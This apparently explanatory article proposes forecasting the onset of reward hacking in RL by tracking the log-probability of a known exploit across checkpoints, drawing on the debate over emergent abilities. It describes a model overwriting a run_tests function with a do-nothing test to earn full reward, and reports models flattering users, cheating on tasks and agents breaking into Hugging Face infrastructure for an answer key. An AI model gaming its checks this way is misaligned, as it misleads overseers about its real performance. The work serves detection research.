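# Using the log-probability of known exploits to predict the onset of reward hacking

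## Reward hacking, its onset and the idea of watching a probability

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a model earns high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward, without doing the intended task. In language models it often starts abruptly. A model can train for many steps with almost no sign of it and then, within a few dozen more, do it most of the time. One proposal for predicting this change is to take a known exploit, compute the probability the model assigns to it at successive points in training, and watch whether that probability rises. The idea borrows from an argument that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities come from all-or-nothing scoring.

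### A model that writes its own tests

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a checker scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is called the reward, and the checker can be a program or a model. The model being trained is called the policy. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over outputs, given a prompt, and an output sampled from it is called a rollout.

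Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a research post from a company that trains models this way, attributes reward hacking to a gap between what designers want and what they reward. Their intention is in human terms, but the reward has to be measurable, so it is simpler than the intention. The two are correlated most of the time but never identical.

A small coding environment makes the gap easy to see. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with about four billion parameters, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. A typical problem is to find the median of two sorted arrays. The model answers in Python, and the checker runs its code against unit tests, which compare the code's results with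 the right ones. Code that compiles earns a reward of 0.5, and passing every test adds 3.0, so a working solution earns 3.5.

The flaw is in how the checker starts the tests. According to the prompt, the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". If the model's own code defines a function with that name, the new definition replaces the real one, and the checker runs the model's tests instead. A function that does nothing will pass, so a wrong median program that includes one earns 3.5, the same as a correct program. The prompt contains no hint that this is possible, and Wong and colleagues had not trained the model on such tricks.

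An exploit is an output of this kind, one that earns reward through a flaw in the reward or its checker without doing the intended task. Exploits of the same flaw can look different. Wong and colleagues saw test functions that return immediately, check only a few hard-coded cases, or print values instead of comparing them, and tests with wrong answers chosen to match a wrong solution. To tell exploits from honest work, they also ran each program against the real tests, which did not affect the reward once the model had overwritten the test function. A rollout counts as reward hacking if it passes its own tests and fails the real ones. If it overwrites the function but still solves the problem, it is counted separately as a correct answer with an attempted hack.

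Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in about 0.09% of its outputs. Each training step uses 16 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, or 256 rollouts in total. The training method, GRPO, scores each rollout against the others from the same prompt. At the starting rate, an attempt to hack would appear about once every four or five steps. All observed runs in the first version of the environment still began hacking at about 80 to 100 steps. In evaluation, the trained model hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases it solved the problem but still replaced the test function. The evaluation prompts gave the test function other names, so the model had learned something more general than writing "run_tests". A model trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

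The later experiments by Wong and colleagues ran for 400 steps, each repeated with ten random seeds. All ten unmonitored runs on the standard problems ended in hacking. On an easier set of problems, only 60% did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. When a policy starts using an exploit evidently depends on more than the loophole itself.

Larger models do similar things in messier settings. Wong and colleagues list cases from leading developers, including models that flatter users, cheat on machine-learning tasks by using the test data, and bypass the programs that evaluate code. They also note a suggested link between reward hacking and an incident in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to get the answer key of a cybersecurity benchmark.

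### Hack rate and onset

The hack rate is the share of sampled rollouts that are exploits. If 64 of the 256 rollouts in a step are exploits, the hack rate at that step is 25%. Onset is the first training step at which the hack rate passes a stated threshold. Researchers have set this threshold at very different levels.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) set a threshold near the low end in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, where they train policies against a judge, a second language model that grades the answers. They test the policy every 10 steps and date onset to the first of two consecutive tests at which a given exploit's share has risen by at least 5 percentage points since step 0. They measure the rise rather than the level so that the judge's existing mistakes do not count as hacking. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, uses a 10% threshold in its write-up *reward hacking indicators* and says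 it chose the figure arbitrarily. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, require 25% at two consecutive evaluations, which their coding model reached at about step 164. Prime Intellect uses 50%, and Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, likewise put onset at half of all rollouts.

Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking once exploits outnumber correct answers, so the threshold depends on how good the model is at the task and isn't a fixed percentage. The hack rate must pass 20% if the model still solves a fifth of its problems, and nearly 50% if it solves nearly half. This definition may account for some of the 70-step delay on easier problems, but it is unlikely to explain all the runs on those problems that never hacked.

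The choice of threshold matters less when the rise is steep. Prime Intellect planted an arbitrary hidden reward for using the word "silver" in short pieces of prose, and the share of outputs containing the word went from near zero to about half in roughly 20 steps, so any threshold in between gives much the same onset date. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the threshold in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They built judges with a known bias, which gave a bonus to answers with some irrelevant feature. They dated onset using both the gap between the biased and unbiased scores and the share of high-scoring answers that showed the feature, and tried 12 pairs of thresholds for each run. All 12 dates fell between steps 91 and 95 in a run that rewarded a set closing phrase in health advice, but they ranged from step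 301 to step 443 in a run that rewarded a fixed three-part format.

Lead time, the number of training steps between a warning and onset, is uncertain for the same reason. A warning at step 290 of the three-part-format run would have come 11 steps before onset under the most lenient pair of thresholds and 153 steps before it under the strictest.

Studies also differ in what they count as an exploit, so two that report the same onset step may have measured different behaviors. Deng and colleagues use the same overwritten test function as Wong and colleagues, but they also count a rollout as a hack when its code is correct and its replacement tests are too weak. Under that rule, the 79% hack rate above could rise to as much as 93%. Beigi and colleagues count a program as a hack if it passes at least 80% of the flawed tests and less than 10% of the complete ones.

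### The probability of a text

A hack rate is measured by counting the hacks in sampled outputs, so it stays at zero until a hack is sampled. The proposal instead uses the probability that the policy assigns to the text of a known exploit, which can be computed even if the policy never produces that text.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Since such products quickly become tiny, it is usual to work with their natural logarithm, the log-probability. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

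log P(text | prompt) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(last token),

where each term is conditional on everything before it.

Suppose that the do-nothing test function consists of four tokens (a real model would split it somewhat differently) and that the policy gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The product is 0.0072, or about one chance in 139. The log-probability is −3.91 − 0.69 − 0.11 − 0.22 = −4.93. Most of that comes from the first token, where the policy either starts to define the function or does something else. Once it has started, each remaining token is much more likely. If training doubles the first probability to 0.04 and doesn't change the others, the log-probability rises to −4.24. Doubling a probability always adds 0.69 to its logarithm, and a tenfold increase adds 2.30, however small the probability was before.

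Actual values are far lower because the texts are longer. EleutherAI scored openings of reasoning that tended to lead a model toward exploits. Openings of five words had a log-probability of about −15.8, or one chance in seven million. At a hundred words the figure was about −146, a probability with 63 zeros after the decimal point. A text that unlikely will practically never come up in sampling, but its log-probability can still be tracked as it rises or falls during training.

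Another useful quantity is the log-odds that a rollout is an exploit. If p is the probability of an exploit in any wording, the log-odds are log(p/(1−p)). The table compares them with log p.

| Probability of exploiting, p | log p | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.91 | −6.91 |
| 1% | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 10% | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.11 | 2.20 |

The two columns are nearly the same for rare events. They diverge as p grows, because log p cannot exceed zero while the log-odds keep rising. Both scales make the early part of the increase visible. A rise from 0.1% to 1% would be barely visible on an ordinary plot of the hack rate, but it adds 2.31 to the log-odds, slightly more than a rise from 10% to 50%.

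### The proposal

With these quantities the proposal takes three steps.

1. Write down a known exploit. In the running example this would be the median problem together with a complete bad answer: a wrong program, followed by a test function that does nothing. This fixed text is the reference exploit.
2. Score it at every checkpoint, that is, at every saved copy of the policy. The researcher feeds in the prompt and the reference exploit and adds up the log-probabilities of the exploit's tokens. The policy does not have to generate anything.
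3. Extrapolate the curve. The researcher plots the scores against training steps, fits a trend, and treats a steady rise as a warning that the policy is on its way to onset.

EleutherAI tried a version of this as one of several methods, but on a model that learned from examples of exploits rather than from a reward. The group scored example exploits at each early checkpoint, fitted a line to the scores against the logarithm of the checkpoint number, and used the slope to predict whether the model would later exploit more than 10% of the time.

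The advantage of measuring an exploit's log-probability over counting its occurrences is clearest when the exploit is rare. A full 400-step run in the environment of Wong and colleagues produces 102,400 rollouts. An exploit with a steady probability of one in a million would most likely never appear in them. With a steady probability ten times higher, it would appear about once on average, and a single occurrence is almost no evidence of a trend. The exploit's log-probability would differ by 2.30 between the two cases, and a researcher could measure that difference without waiting for the exploit to occur.

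The log-probability of the reference exploit gives a usable warning only if it rises before the hack rate does, early enough to leave some lead time, and stays reasonably flat in runs where hacking never takes hold. Its usefulness also depends on how much someone must know in advance, because the procedure starts from an exploit that is already written down and the policy may find a different one.

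## The argument that sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing metrics

The proposal assumes that a gradual change underlies an abrupt one. This assumption comes from a debate about emergent abilities, which large language models have and smaller ones seem to lack.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper plotted models' test scores against the computation used to train them. On many tasks, scores stayed close to random guessing as computation increased by several orders of magnitude, then rose well above it. On a test of simple arithmetic, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), where scores rose sharply. In LaMDA, a similar family from Google, the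 rise came at 68 billion. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that the larger ones would also fail.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring was partly responsible for the sudden jumps. An exact-match metric gives credit only when the whole answer is right, so it can hide small improvements that build on each other. To check, they measured cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of the right answer, on six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a suite of over 200 benchmarks. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were still close to random.

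They still considered this explanation incomplete, because scores also rose sharply on classification tasks, where an answer has no parts that could earn partial credit. They also could not use the loss to predict the scale at which the score would rise sharply, and a forecast of reward hacking needs that kind of prediction.

### A smooth loss and an abrupt score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the stronger claim that the metric creates the jump. Their model of how this happens starts from scaling laws, the empirical finding that a language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows. For a model with N parameters, they write the loss per token as

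loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, so the chance of getting one token right is

p(N) = exp(−loss(N)),

which rises smoothly toward 1. Now suppose that the answer has L tokens and the metric requires all of them to be right. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the expected score is

exact match ≈ p^L.

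For example, suppose an answer is five tokens long, and the loss starts at 1.2 and halves with each tenfold increase in model size.

| Relative size | Loss per token | p | Exact match, p^5 | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 5% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 22% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 47% | 0.7 |

The smallest model seems unable to do the task when scored by exact match. But the number of wrong tokens falls steadily as models get larger, and even the smallest model gets about one and a half tokens right on average. The contrast is greater for longer answers, because the probability of getting all L tokens right, p^L, stays near zero until the per-token probability p is close to 1.

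Taking the logarithm removes the distortion, since log(p^L) = L log p = −L × loss. On a log scale, the exact-match score is the loss multiplied by a constant, so it is as smooth as the loss. The proposal for reward hacking uses this same step.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not really independent. In a sum, for example, a model that fails to carry may get two digits wrong as a result. The log-probability of a fixed text doesn't require independence, because each term is conditional on the tokens before it.

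The formula p^L doesn't cover multiple-choice questions, but the usual metric for those also has a cutoff. It gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. If the right option climbs from 10% to 30% while a wrong one stays at 31%, the score stays at 0, and a slight further rise changes it to 1. This answered Wei and colleagues' earlier point about classification.

Schaeffer and colleagues named two other causes of apparent jumps, both sampling problems. The first is a test set too small to measure low success rates. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero and look incapable. The second is testing only a few large models, which leaves too few points to show the shape of the upper part of the curve.

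### The tests on arithmetic and BIG-Bench

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this argument on four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, that multiplied two two-digit numbers and added two four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped with model size. Rescoring the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, showed steady improvement instead. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. This is the pattern expected if a model gets each token right with probability p, and so gets an L-token answer right with probability p^L.

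Schaeffer and colleagues relied mostly on published results for BIG-Bench. In a hand-labeled list of claimed cases, emergence appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, although it should appear under any reasonable metric if it were a property of models and tasks. Exact string match and the multiple-choice score accounted for over 92% of the cases. On tasks where LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer. They could also produce jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable metric.

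In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out two weaknesses in this evidence. First, edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic error. If the correct sum is 9724, an answer of 2724 is one edit away but off by 7,000. Second, the plots with extra test data use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest.

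The objection about the axis is fair, and it limits how far the argument applies to reward hacking. A rise in hack rate from 1% to 80% is a real jump whatever the scale of the plot, and the reward that drives training is itself all-or-nothing. The argument still gives a reason to think that something measurable may have changed before the jump.

### From wrong sums to exploits

Like a long sum, an exploit with several steps is all-or-nothing, because it earns nothing if any step fails. Suppose that an agent needs ten steps to exploit a flaw, including finding the script that runs the tests, opening it, changing it and saving it under the right name. Suppose also that the chance of completing each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded, is 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at four successive checkpoints. The table shows the expected results in 256 rollouts, the number in one training step of the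 LeetCode environment.

| Success per step | Probability of the exploit | Log-probability | Expected exploits in 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.000006 | −12.0 | 0.0015 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | −3.6 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | −1.1 | 89 |

Someone counting exploits will probably see none at the first two checkpoints, then a handful, then 89. The log-probability rises throughout, and nearly half of the increase comes between the first two checkpoints.

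A count of zero puts only a loose upper bound on an exploit's rate. If the true rate is q, then n independent rollouts contain no exploits with probability (1−q)^n. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so after zero hits in n rollouts we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. For 256 rollouts the bound is 1.2%, far above the rate at either of the first two checkpoints. Lowering it to the rate at the first checkpoint would take about half a million rollouts, or nearly 2,000 training steps. Pooling rollouts from many steps lowers the bound, but it then applies to the average rate over those steps, and the rate may be changing. The formula also assumes that rollouts are independent. In the LeetCode environment 16 rollouts share each problem, so if the exploit is likely on only a few problems, the bound from 256 rollouts is looser than the formula implies.

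The example exaggerates how evenly the difficulty is spread across tokens. In the four-token test function described earlier, most of the improbability lies in the first token. If training raised only that token's probability, from 0.02 to 0.9, the probability of the whole function would rise in proportion, from 0.7% to 32%, with no compounding. If the hack rate still rose sharply within a few dozen steps, the cause would have to be how training changes that one probability, which the p^L model does not describe.

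### Training steps instead of model sizes

The original argument concerns curves that compare models of different sizes, but a reward-hacking curve follows one model over its training steps. Some evidence suggests that the argument still applies, at least during pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined BIG-Bench tasks on which fully trained models improve suddenly with size, and found that performance on those tasks grew smoothly during training. However, it also reports that the learning curve of a specific task is still hard to predict.

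The argument also needs a loss that falls smoothly, and this part applies much less well to reference exploits. Scaling laws describe an average over a huge number of texts, while a reference exploit is a single text. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tracked the loss on individual examples during training and grouped examples whose losses changed at the same time. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, this grouping identified the positions of the digits. When they also split each change in loss by the direction in which the model's weights moved, they recovered the skill of carrying a digit too. They conclude that a model goes through many sudden improvements during training, most of which disappear when all the data are averaged into one curve.

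Averaging over many skills can hide sudden jumps in each one. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), Zhilin Zhao describes a model that learns separate skills, each in one go, and whose total loss is the combined frequency of the skills it still lacks. If it learns common skills first and rare ones later, the total can fall smoothly even though every skill arrives suddenly. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) found a similar pattern in a language model. The overall validation loss looked smooth, but the model was improving in a series of separate breakthroughs, first in its use of long stretches of context and then in its use of shorter ones.

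An exploit is further from the original setting than any of these examples, because pretraining at least lowers the loss on its training text. Reinforcement learning updates the policy on the outputs it samples, so no update targets the exploit until the policy samples it. Before then, the exploit's probability changes only as a side effect of updates on other outputs. It could rise, fall or stay the same, and the scaling laws give no reason to expect it to rise steadily.

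Even in ordinary training on text, models with similar average loss can differ in a particular ability. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who continued to train Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model, on Basque. One version saw only Basque, and the other also saw 20% English. The two became almost equally good at predicting Basque text, but on multiple-choice questions the version with some English gained eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only version never made a similar gain. The gap in predictability between right and wrong answers showed the difference earlier. In the Basque-only version, this gap began to deteriorate immediately, but it changed which answer the model chose only around step 3,000. This is encouraging for tracking the log-probability of a particular text, since the overall loss did not reveal the difference.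 It also suggests that the text's log-probability needs to be compared with that of a well-chosen alternative.

### Jumps under continuous metrics

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports cases where a continuous metric does not remove the jump, which is evidence that the metric alone does not cause it. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested checkpoints saved during training, so their evidence covers changes within a single run as well as differences between model sizes. On four benchmarks, two of exam questions and two of math word problems, all three models stayed at the level of guessing until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. On the exam questions, the turning point remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with two continuous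 metrics, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score.

The Brier score started to fall before the turning point, but Du and colleagues explain that this was not hidden progress. Assigning 25% to each of four options gives a Brier score of 0.75. A model with a higher (worse) score can approach 0.75 by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without knowing any more of the right ones. Switching to a logarithm would not reveal earlier progress either, because if a probability stays at 25%, its logarithm also stays constant.

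Other work has found abrupt changes in the loss itself. Berti and colleagues cite Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed synthetic biographies into a large web corpus. Below a certain share of biographies, the model memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transition remained when they measured validation loss instead of a thresholded score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of language, including word length and vocabulary, shift together during training, and presents this as a direct reply to Schaeffer and colleagues. This is weaker evidence here because none of those measures is the probability of a given text.

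Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that partly supports both sides. They trained hundreds of small models per size on an addition task, changing only the random seed, and tested the models on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly learned to handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could still see a sudden jump if one model fell in the failing group and the next larger one fell in the successful group.

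The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer, so the split was not a product of scoring. They also took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, randomly reset part of it in 80 different ways, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the copies split into two groups even when measured by log-probability.

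This complicates a method that monitors a single run. In these experiments, the chance that a run succeeds changes gradually, but that chance is defined only across many runs, and any single run may still change abruptly. Reward hacking can also vary between seeds. On the easier LeetCode problems, only 60% of runs ended in hacking. The parallel is loose, since Zhao and colleagues compared finished models rather than following each one step by step. Still, it means a smooth curve from one run is weak evidence about how the next will behave.

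The same point may explain a result that seems to favor the skeptics. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two collections of models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition as model size increased, although some curves went down as well as up. Statistics over thousands of models can change gradually even if many of the individual models improved suddenly.

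### Competing answers

Some of the skeptics themselves found a further difficulty. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined where predictability is lost between log-probabilities and test scores. Across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they correlated the score on each question with the computation used in training. On a benchmark of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the available options. It did not recover when they used the Brier score, and it was lower still when they used accuracy.

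Predictability is lost because whether the model answers correctly depends on how probability is spread over the wrong options, as well as on the probability of the right one. Suppose the right one of four options has a probability of 0.4. If the other three share the rest equally, each has 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one of them has the whole 0.6, the model answers wrongly.

This doesn't carry over directly to sampled rollouts, where an exploit with probability 0.4 will appear about 40% of the time whatever the alternatives are. But competing outputs still affect onset, because under GRPO the effect of an exploit's reward depends on how well the honest attempts score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues also found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as training computation increases. The log-probability of a reference exploit could similarly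 rise because the policy has become better at writing Python in the expected format, while honest solutions gain just as much. A rise is more informative if the log-probability of an honest solution to the same problem doesn't rise too.

### Continuous, smooth and predictable

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. It cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples, and in models' internal representations within single training runs. This conclusion seems right. Log-probability could still give some warning, but how much depends on which of three properties its curve has.

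A curve is continuous if small enough changes in the model produce only small changes in the curve. Log-probabilities are continuous in the standard language model design, because the model's probabilities vary continuously with its weights and no token has a probability of exactly zero. A continuous probability can still go from 0.1% to 90% in 20 steps, and a single large update can move it a long way.

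Smoothness is stronger than continuity because it also requires the slope to change gradually. The exam scores reported by Du and colleagues are roughly continuous but not smooth, since they are flat at first and then start to climb. Nothing in the flat part shows that a climb is coming. If an exploit's log-probability behaves like this, the warning cannot begin before the climb does, and the lead time is the time between the start of the climb and the onset of reward hacking.

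Even a smooth curve can be hard to extrapolate. In the ten-step example, the log-probability rises from −12.0 to −6.9 between the first two checkpoints. A straight line through these points gives −1.8 at the third, a probability of 16%, but the true probability is 2.8%. At the fourth checkpoint the line is above zero, which is impossible for a log-probability. The tenth root of the exploit's probability is the success rate per step, which rises by exactly 0.2 at each checkpoint. Someone who knew that the exploit had ten equally difficult steps could extrapolate this rate and predict the rest perfectly, but researchers will rarely know that much about a real exploit.

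Predicting the onset depends as much on the curve's slope as on its shape. If a log-probability of −12 rises by 0.1 per training step, it will reach −2.3, a probability of 10%, after 97 steps. If it rises by 0.08 per step, it will take 121 steps, and if the curve levels off at −6, it will never reach −2.3. The early part of the curve may look much the same in all three cases.

Extrapolation has worked in some settings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that Snell and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in less capable models. They measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and could then predict from small models whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Berti and colleagues report that Wu and Lo (2024) noticed that scores on easy and hard questions can move in opposite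 directions as models grow, so the average stays flat and then jumps. Fitting the two groups separately predicted the jump better than fitting one S-shaped curve to the average. Both methods predict larger models' abilities from smaller ones, and rely on more than a trend line fitted to one quantity.

There is less evidence on forecasts within a single run. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all demonstrations that internal changes precede changes in behavior are retrospective. Researchers study the finished model, work out which quantity would have been informative, and then measure it at earlier checkpoints. Choosing a reference exploit after a run has begun to hack would give the forecast the same benefit of hindsight. For a fair test, researchers have to fix the exploit, the trend and the alarm threshold before anyone knows how the run ends.

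## How the log-probability of an exploit is computed and read

An exploit's log-probability is a sum of token log-probabilities. Even if the reference exploit is fixed before a run, a researcher has to decide which tokens to count, what text to put before them and how to combine the results from different prompts. These choices can change the shape of the log-probability curve as well as its height.

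### The scoring procedure

The researcher starts with a set of prompts and a reference exploit for each. For the median problem, for example, the exploit is the wrong program with a `run_tests` function that does nothing. The procedure is the same at every checkpoint.

1. Put the prompt in the model's own chat format. Developers train chat models with special markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer.
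2. Place the reference exploit where the model's answer would go.
3. Run the model once over the whole text to get a probability for each token.
4. Take the logarithms of the exploit's token probabilities and add them. The prompt's tokens are context and do not count.

The format matters because a missing or unfamiliar marker can make any answer look improbable. In its experiments, EleutherAI trained each model in that model's native format. Including the marker that closes the answer makes the sum the log-probability that the model writes exactly this text and stops, while leaving it out gives the log-probability that the answer begins with this text. Leaving it out usually makes more sense, since an exploit with a comment added at the end is still an exploit.

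The source of the text also affects the score. EleutherAI compared openings for a model's reasoning from three sources: a fine-tuned copy of that model, a fine-tuned model from another family, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At a hundred words, the copy's openings had a log-probability of about −146, the other model's −265, and Claude's −328. A reference exploit written by a person or another model may therefore start with a very low log-probability because its style is unlike the policy's own.

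In tasks with tools, part of the transcript comes from the environment. An agent might list a directory, read the file names that come back and then open the test script. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models that call a search engine, and they counted only the tokens of the model's own actions. With x for the prompt, y for actions and o for tool outputs, the score is

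log P = log P(y₀ | x) + log P(y₁ | x, y₀, o₀) + log P(y₂ | x, y₀, o₀, y₁, o₁) + …

The tool outputs stay in the context, but their tokens are left out of the sum. The policy doesn't write them, so how well it predicts them doesn't affect whether it will exploit. If they were included, a 200-token directory listing at −1 per token would add −200 to the sum, and a slight improvement in guessing file names could outweigh changes in the policy's own tokens. The score is conditional on these particular tool outputs, and equals the log-probability of the whole trajectory only if the environment always returns the same outputs for the same actions.

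### Forty tokens in one sum

Suppose that a reference exploit has 40 tokens. Of these, 34 are routine, such as brackets, indentation and keywords that the preceding text almost determines. Each has a log-probability of −0.1, or a probability of about 0.90. The other six are the decisive tokens, where the text departs from honest work by starting a second function, naming it `run_tests` and leaving it empty. Each of these has a log-probability of −3, or a probability of about 0.05. The sum is 34 × (−0.1) + 6 × (−3) = −21.4. The table compares this starting point with two hypothetical later checkpoints.

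| Checkpoint | Routine tokens | Decisive tokens | Sum | Probability | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.1 | −3 | −21.4 | 5 in 10¹⁰ | −0.54 |
| Only routine tokens improve | −0.05 | −3 | −19.7 | 3 in 10⁹ | −0.49 |
| Only decisive tokens improve | −0.1 | −1 | −9.4 | 8 in 100,000 | −0.24 |

When only the routine tokens become more probable, the sum rises by 1.7, and this exact text becomes about five and a half times as probable. The policy's tendency to exploit may not have changed, because the policy may just have settled on one way of indenting code, which moves probability to this text from other layouts of the same exploit. A rise of 0.28 on each decisive token would also raise the sum by 1.7, so the sum alone does not distinguish the two cases.

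A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so these 34 routine tokens, at −0.1 each, can raise the sum by at most 3.4. Any larger rise must come at least partly from the decisive tokens. This limit is less helpful for long exploits, because 500 routine tokens at −0.1 each could raise the sum by 50 without any change in the decisive tokens.

Some researchers divide the sum by the number of tokens. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), for example, defines a model's confidence in an answer as its mean log-probability per token. For a single reference exploit, this only rescales the curve, because the length is fixed. But the new scale can make a large change look small. In the table, the mean rises by just 0.3 when the decisive tokens become more likely, although the whole exploit becomes about 160,000 times as probable.

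Means are more misleading when exploits differ in length. Adding 40 more routine tokens to the example lowers the sum from −21.4 to −25.4, which makes the text 55 times less probable, but raises the mean from −0.54 to −0.32. The sum is the right measure of how close an exploit is to being sampled.

### Combining several prompts

An exploit can be far more probable on one problem than on another, say 0.01 on one and 10⁻¹⁰ on the other. Averaging the base-10 logarithms, −2 and −10, gives −6, which corresponds to a probability of one in a million. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.005, or one in 200, which has a logarithm of about −2.3.

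If training draws the two problems equally often, one in 200 rollouts will contain this exploit, so the average probability is the better guide to when the exploit will first appear. However, it depends almost entirely on the more vulnerable problem. If the smaller probability rose ten-thousandfold, to 10⁻⁶, the average probability would hardly change, while the average logarithm would rise from −6 to −4.

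In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely different prompts were to draw harmful outputs from several Claude models. The risk was often concentrated in the few prompts with the highest probabilities, which is a reason to watch those prompts. They fitted a trend to the ten highest values to estimate the worst case in a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. They extrapolated to more prompts for a fixed model, not to later training steps, but their method depends on the highest probabilities, which an average of logarithms obscures.

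When EleutherAI estimates the rate of a type of exploit, it also averages the probabilities across problems and then takes the logarithm. Its code computes this from log-probabilities with a standard function, logsumexp, because the probabilities themselves can be too small for a computer to store.

The average logarithm still helps detect a broad shift at low probabilities, so it makes sense to plot both averages, or a curve for every prompt. SimHack (Deng et al.) likewise tracks a separate distribution of behaviors for each prompt.

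### Sampling settings and reasoning

The procedure so far uses the model's original probabilities, but the software that generates rollouts often changes them before sampling, for example by applying a temperature, T. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature below 1 makes rare tokens rarer. If the policy gives a 2% chance to starting the test function and 98% to one alternative, sampling at a temperature of 0.6 cuts the 2% to 0.15%.

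Another setting, top-p, removes rare tokens. The sampler keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p, and discards the rest. With p = 0.95, the 98% alternative is enough to reach the limit, so the exploit has a probability of zero and a log-probability of minus infinity. If training slowly raises the probability of the exploit's token, the sampler will begin to include it at about 5%, and the exploit will suddenly go from impossible to fairly common. The log-probability computed without top-p would show the probability approaching this threshold.

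A forecast should therefore score the exploit at the temperature used for rollouts. Top-p is best left out of the score and checked separately. Neither adjustment is needed if the rollouts sample from the model's own distribution, which means temperature 1 without top-p. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) used these settings for this reason when they compared probabilities from two software systems in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*.

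Models that reason before answering raise a harder question. The probability of an exploit in the answer is a sum over every line of reasoning z that might come before it:

P(exploit | prompt) = Σ P(z | prompt) × P(exploit | prompt, z).

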